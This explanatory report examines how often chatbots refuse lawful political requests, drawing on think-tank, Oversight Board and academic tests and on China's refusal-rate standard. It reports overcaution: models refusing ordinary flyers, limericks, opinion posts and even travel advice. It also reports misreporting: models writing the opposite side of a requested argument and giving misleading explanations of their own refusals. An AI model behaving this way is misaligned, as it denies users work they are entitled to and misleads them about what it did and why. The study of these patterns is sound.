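The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, tested chatbots for its February 2024 report, *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*. Its researchers requested lawful but controversial text, such as the main arguments for keeping transgender women out of women's tournaments, and Facebook posts supporting and opposing such views. Most of the chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts, and they often wrote for one side of an argument but not the other.

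The think tank's next report, *That Violates My Policies* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues, 2025), describes a similar test of eight models in August and September 2025. Each model received 24 requests for arguments and 40 for Facebook posts. The table shows the share of prompts answered by models from the three companies with published results for both years.

| Company | Arguments, 2024 | Arguments, 2025 | Posts, 2024 | Posts, 2025 | All prompts, 2024 | All prompts, 2025 |
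|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | 100% | 0% | 58% | 36% | 73% |
| Google | 70% | 100% | 33% | 85% | 46% | 91% |
| OpenAI | 100% | 100% | 56% | 68% | 71% | 80% |

Most of the improvement came from the Facebook posts. The researchers had expanded the set of prompts since 2024 and submitted each one only once, so OpenAI's nine-point rise could be due to chance. The gains for Anthropic and Google are much too large to be due to chance.

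American states were passing more AI laws during this period, including California's two laws on election deepfakes. If those laws made chatbots more cautious about politics, other forces more than offset the effect. Refusals might have fallen further without the laws, but the test can't show that because it had no comparison group of models unaffected by them.

A falling refusal rate can also hide a different kind of caution. In another chapter of the report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University generated opinion questions from news headlines and asked models to argue both yes and no. No model refused. But when asked for a social media post answering no, the GPT and DeepSeek models each answered yes 22% of the time. When asked for a post answering yes, GPT answered no 11% of the time and DeepSeek 13%. Another model, GPT-4o, judged which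 side each post took, so some of these reversals may be labelling errors.

The reversals varied by topic. GPT was reluctant to write posts against free-speech principles, and DeepSeek was reluctant to write that China was destabilising the Middle East. A user who asks for one argument and gets the opposite has also been denied what they asked for, but a simple count of refusals would treat the response as a success.

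### Scores for laws and scores for models

The think tank also rated six jurisdictions on how well their laws protect speech involving generative AI. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues gave the United States 93.8%, the European Union 91.3%, Brazil 85.8%, South Korea 70.0%, India 58.5% and China 12.0%. They scored the eight models separately, using the prompt test and 27 questions about each company's policies, openness and support for users.

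| Model | Home jurisdiction | Score for its laws | Model's overall score | Prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | United States | 93.8% | 65.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | United States | 93.8% | 60.3% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | United States | 93.8% | 58.6% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | 93.8% | 58.4% | 91% |
| Llama 4 | United States | 93.8% | 57.9% | 95% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | European Union | 91.3% | 45.8% | 95% |
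| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | 12.0% | 31.5% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | China | 12.0% | 21.9% | 53% |

The models' overall scores fall in the same order as the scores for their jurisdictions' laws, with the American models first, Mistral next and the Chinese models last. But this comparison covers only three jurisdictions, since it includes no models from Brazil, South Korea or India. The share of prompts answered follows the laws much less closely. Models from five American companies answered between 73% and 100% of the prompts, although the companies are all based in the same legal system. Mistral answered a larger share than three of the five, and DeepSeek answered as many prompts as GPT-5 and more than Claude.

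Only the two Chinese models refused requests for arguments, and all of those refusals were on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre, the treatment of Uyghurs or Taiwan. Claude refused only requests for Facebook posts, which suggests that it treated writing advocacy as riskier than explaining a view.

The think tank The Future of Free Speech warned in its press release *New Report* (2025) that the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act give companies a reason to restrict lawful political content. Mistral, a French company, answered 95% of the prompts, which does not support that warning. But the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models had applied for only a few weeks at the time of the test. American companies also sell their models in Europe, so where a developer is based is a poor guide to which laws it worries about.

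### Changes that no law required

OpenAI changed how it trains models to handle risky questions when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Under the older approach, a model refused if the request looked harmful and otherwise answered fully. This works badly for questions that both a hobbyist and an attacker might ask, such as how much current it takes to light a firework. The new approach, which OpenAI calls safe completion, focuses on the answer instead of the request. Training penalises dangerous content in the reply, more heavily when it is more serious, and otherwise rewards usefulness. The model can then explain the general principle, leave out details that would help an attacker and point the user to safer sources.

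Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues collected reports of similar changes at other companies. Meta said that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of debated political and social questions, compared with 7% for its predecessor. Google worked on reducing Gemini 2.5's refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic said that when requests were ambiguous, Claude Sonnet 4 gave general information instead of refusing outright more often than Claude Sonnet 3.7 did.

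No American law passed in that period required models to answer more questions. Companies had a competitive reason to change, since users dislike refusals, and a political one. Conservatives had long complained that chatbots refused requests from their side, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that they considered ideologically neutral. The companies lowered their refusal rates while libel law and product liability for AI were as unsettled as before, so many of the earlier refusals must have gone beyond what the companies thought the law required.

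Google made the opposite choice about elections. In December 2023 it announced that, "out of an abundance of caution", it would limit which election questions its chatbot would answer the following year. By March 2024 the chatbot, now called Gemini, was telling people who asked about candidates in the United States and India to try Google Search.

No American law required Google to set these limits. In February 2024 an Indian minister accused Google of breaking the country's technology rules after Gemini answered a question about whether the prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. On 1 March the Indian government told platforms to seek permission before releasing unreliable models, but it dropped the demand two weeks later. Google had announced its limits before the dispute began, so the dispute can't have been the original cause.

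Reputation is a better explanation. In the same month as the Modi answer, Gemini's image generator drew worldwide ridicule for producing racially diverse pictures of Nazi soldiers. Google also lost less from refusing than a rival would have, because users it sent to Google Search were still its customers. The limits outlasted the elections that prompted them. In March 2025, TechCrunch found that Gemini still often declined political questions that ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's chatbot answered.

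### The Oversight Board's ten countries

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is the most detailed test of whether refusals follow national laws. The Board reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust, but the Board says the company had no part in this study, which also tested a Meta model.

The researchers chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). In March 2026 they sent seven kinds of request to ten models from six companies. Two were for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three were for a yes or no on whether a government was doing a good job, whether to support it, and whether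 there were good reasons to protest against it. The last two were for an argument justifying violence against the authorities and a violent satirical poem.

The researchers wrote four versions of each request for each place, one each naming an office, a person, an institution and the government in general, and ran every version five times, getting 13,524 responses. They sent the requests in English from an Australian internet address to servers mostly in the United States, told the models to follow the user's instructions exactly, and switched off the cloud providers' extra filters. Ordinary users of a chatbot app might therefore see more refusals. Software sorted the responses into answers and refusals, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a test sample.

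The models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the researchers estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from 2.8 to 27, because there were only ten places. Refusal rates for the other requests did not differ significantly. The models refused 41% of opinion questions about each group of places, and they refused 94% of violent requests about permissive places and 92% about restrictive ones.

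The average for flyers and limericks combines very different models. The table gives eight of the ten. Its figures come from the study's text because the labels of six models appear to be swapped in one of the study's tables.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
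| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The two Gemini models come from the same company, yet one refused 30% of requests about restrictive places and the other refused none. A deliberate policy of obeying foreign speech laws would probably have affected both. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China and so faces little legal risk there, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping.

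Two countries also break the pattern. Taiwan protects political speech, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Taiwan's own laws can't explain that, though its dispute with China might. Turkey enforces its laws against insulting the authorities, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five flyers criticising President Erdoğan. Both refused much more often when the flyers were about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia.

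Laws against insulting kings also differ from the uncertain rules that most claims of chilling concern. Thailand's criminal code punishes insulting the king with three to fifteen years in prison. Courts have interpreted "insult" very broadly, but a limerick mocking the king is clearly dangerous in Bangkok. If such a law affects a chatbot's answers in Brisbane, the problem is the law's reach, which clearer drafting would not fix.

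Some refusals cited the law. Gemini 3 Pro responded that it could not produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which prohibit insulting a monarch. But the study shows that a model's explanation of its own behaviour can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes responded that it never wrote protest flyers about any political leader, but it wrote all five that the researchers requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

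The refusals might instead reflect concern for the user's safety. Online text about criticising the Thai king often mentions arrests, and a model trained to avoid harm may have learned to treat the subject as dangerous. The yes-or-no questions offer some support for this. When models answered that there weren't good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, their reasoning mentioned "risk" in 133 of 232 cases (57%), compared with 18 of 145 (12%) for permissive governments. The models were also more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments than restrictive ones, so they don't seem to have learned a general preference for restrictive governments.

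Concern for safety would be reasonable if the user were in Bangkok, but it makes little sense when the user has an Australian address and the servers are American. A protester in Brisbane can lawfully hand out a flyer criticising the Chinese or Saudi government, yet several models would be less likely to help write it. The protester could use Grok 4 Fast or Gemini 3 Flash, which never refused. Someone using an office tool built on another model may not be able to switch, and may not realise that a different model would have answered.

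The Board says it can't identify the cause. Possible causes include patterns in the training data, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, and deliberate restrictions, and several could operate at once. *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Suzor's account of the study, suggests that many of the effects may come from companies failing to check their models rather than from deliberate censorship.

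Differences between companies were clearest on the opinion questions. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash were the most reluctant to give a yes or no, while Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and both DeepSeek models almost always gave one. Gemini 3 Flash's reluctance fits Google's caution about elections. But the researchers tested the underlying model eight months before the American midterms, so the results don't show how the Gemini app answered questions about candidates during the campaign.

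### China's targets for refusing and answering

China's national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025, gives figures for how often a model should refuse. It requires models to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that plainly invite illegal content, and to answer all others.

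An appendix explains how to test this. The developer writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and the tester draws at least 300 from each set. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions from the first set and no more than 5% of those from the second. With 300 questions from each set, it could wrongly answer 15 and wrongly refuse 15 and still meet both limits.

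The questions to refuse cover 17 risks, including inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image and undermining national unity. These phrases are vague, and each developer has to decide which questions fall under them. But Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, and developers have to pass a security assessment before releasing a public chatbot, so they can learn what officials will accept. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, ChinaTalk's explainer on the draft version, concluded that political censorship was the standard's "bottom line".

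The 5% limit is an official penalty for over-refusal, which American and European AI laws lack. It doesn't make Chinese chatbots open, because a model can pass by answering a question about Chinese history with the official version. The questions it must answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", but the standard also requires at least 90% of sampled output to be free of all the listed risks. The standard is formally a recommendation, its appendix is "for reference", and its English translators at Georgetown University doubted that officials could enforce the strictest parts while companies compete so hard.

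In their 2026 study *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu tested whether Chinese models behave differently. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, usually in 100 separate conversations each. Many questions concerned people, protests and web pages that the Chinese government is known to have censored. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

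The Chinese models' answers were also shorter, and some were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers missed the key facts entirely, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Some of these errors may reflect ordinary gaps in the models' knowledge, but they still deprive users of information, and a count of refusals leaves them out.

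Pan and Xu then looked for other explanations. If Chinese training data were responsible, the models should refuse more often in Chinese than in English. They did, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If Chinese developers had weaker technology or more cautious customers, their models should also refuse less sensitive questions about China more often than American models do. On 30 such questions, the difference mostly disappeared.

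Release dates also fit this pattern. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less than the Chinese models released afterwards. But this is only one model, its academic origins might explain its openness, and they say their study doesn't prove causation.

Even so, the case for a legal cause is much stronger here than in any of the other comparisons, because the refusals match the rules in subject and, as far as one model can show, in timing. Most of these refusals are censorship, with companies suppressing answers that the state wants suppressed. A chilling effect appears when companies' caution extends to things nobody meant to ban. For example, Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby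 praise Mao Zedong.

The restrictions can remain in a model when it runs outside its developer's control. The Oversight Board tested DeepSeek's models on cloud servers that the company did not control, and DeepSeek-V3 gave the favourable answer in all 60 of its replies to opinion questions about China's leaders and institutions. Pan and Xu collected the answers for their study in 2023 and 2025. Repeating their questions on models trained since the standard took effect would show whether the 5% limit has reduced refusals or just replaced them with approved answers.

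### Telling the law apart from other causes

The simplest improvement would be to send the same flyer requests to the same chatbot from Bangkok and Brisbane. More refusals in Bangkok would suggest that the company was complying with Thai law. Equal refusal rates would point to something built into the model, such as its training data, or to a company that applies the strictest country's rule everywhere.

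Testing different countries would help separate the effect of a country's laws from the effect of its reputation for repression. Freedom House, an American advocacy group, rates all of the Board's restrictive places "not free", so the study can't show whether models react to insult laws or to dictatorship. Spain is a free country that has convicted people for insulting the Crown. If models mocked the Spanish king as readily as King Charles, insult laws probably don't trigger the refusals.

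Developers of downloadable models sometimes publish both the raw version, trained only to predict text, and the finished version, trained further in how to behave. If the finished version treats Thailand and Chile differently and the raw version doesn't, the difference comes from something the developer did after the first stage of training. But the developer might have done it to avoid prosecution, protect users or avoid bad headlines, and an outsider couldn't tell which.

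Researchers can test whether a company's refusals follow legal risk or fear of embarrassment by choosing subjects that involve mainly one of them. A crude poem about an American president carries almost no legal risk in the United States but could easily become a news story. A false accusation against an unknown shopkeeper carries a real libel risk but would attract little attention. Because that accusation would be harmful, researchers should instead ask for true, well-sourced statements about the shopkeeper, which a company worried about libel might still block. Refusing the poem but answering the shopkeeper questions would suggest that the company fears publicity more than courts. If a company instead dropped whole names from an app, as OpenAI did in 2024, or trimmed health answers after a lawsuit, the losses would be concentrated on people and subjects that had already caused legal trouble.

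None of these tests can uncover a private request from an official. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose government demands that affect their models' answers, as Google and Meta already do for some requests to remove content. It also wants them to tell users when a law has shaped a refusal, and to name the country. The company would have to base that notice on its records of why it imposed the restriction, because the model can't reliably give the reason.
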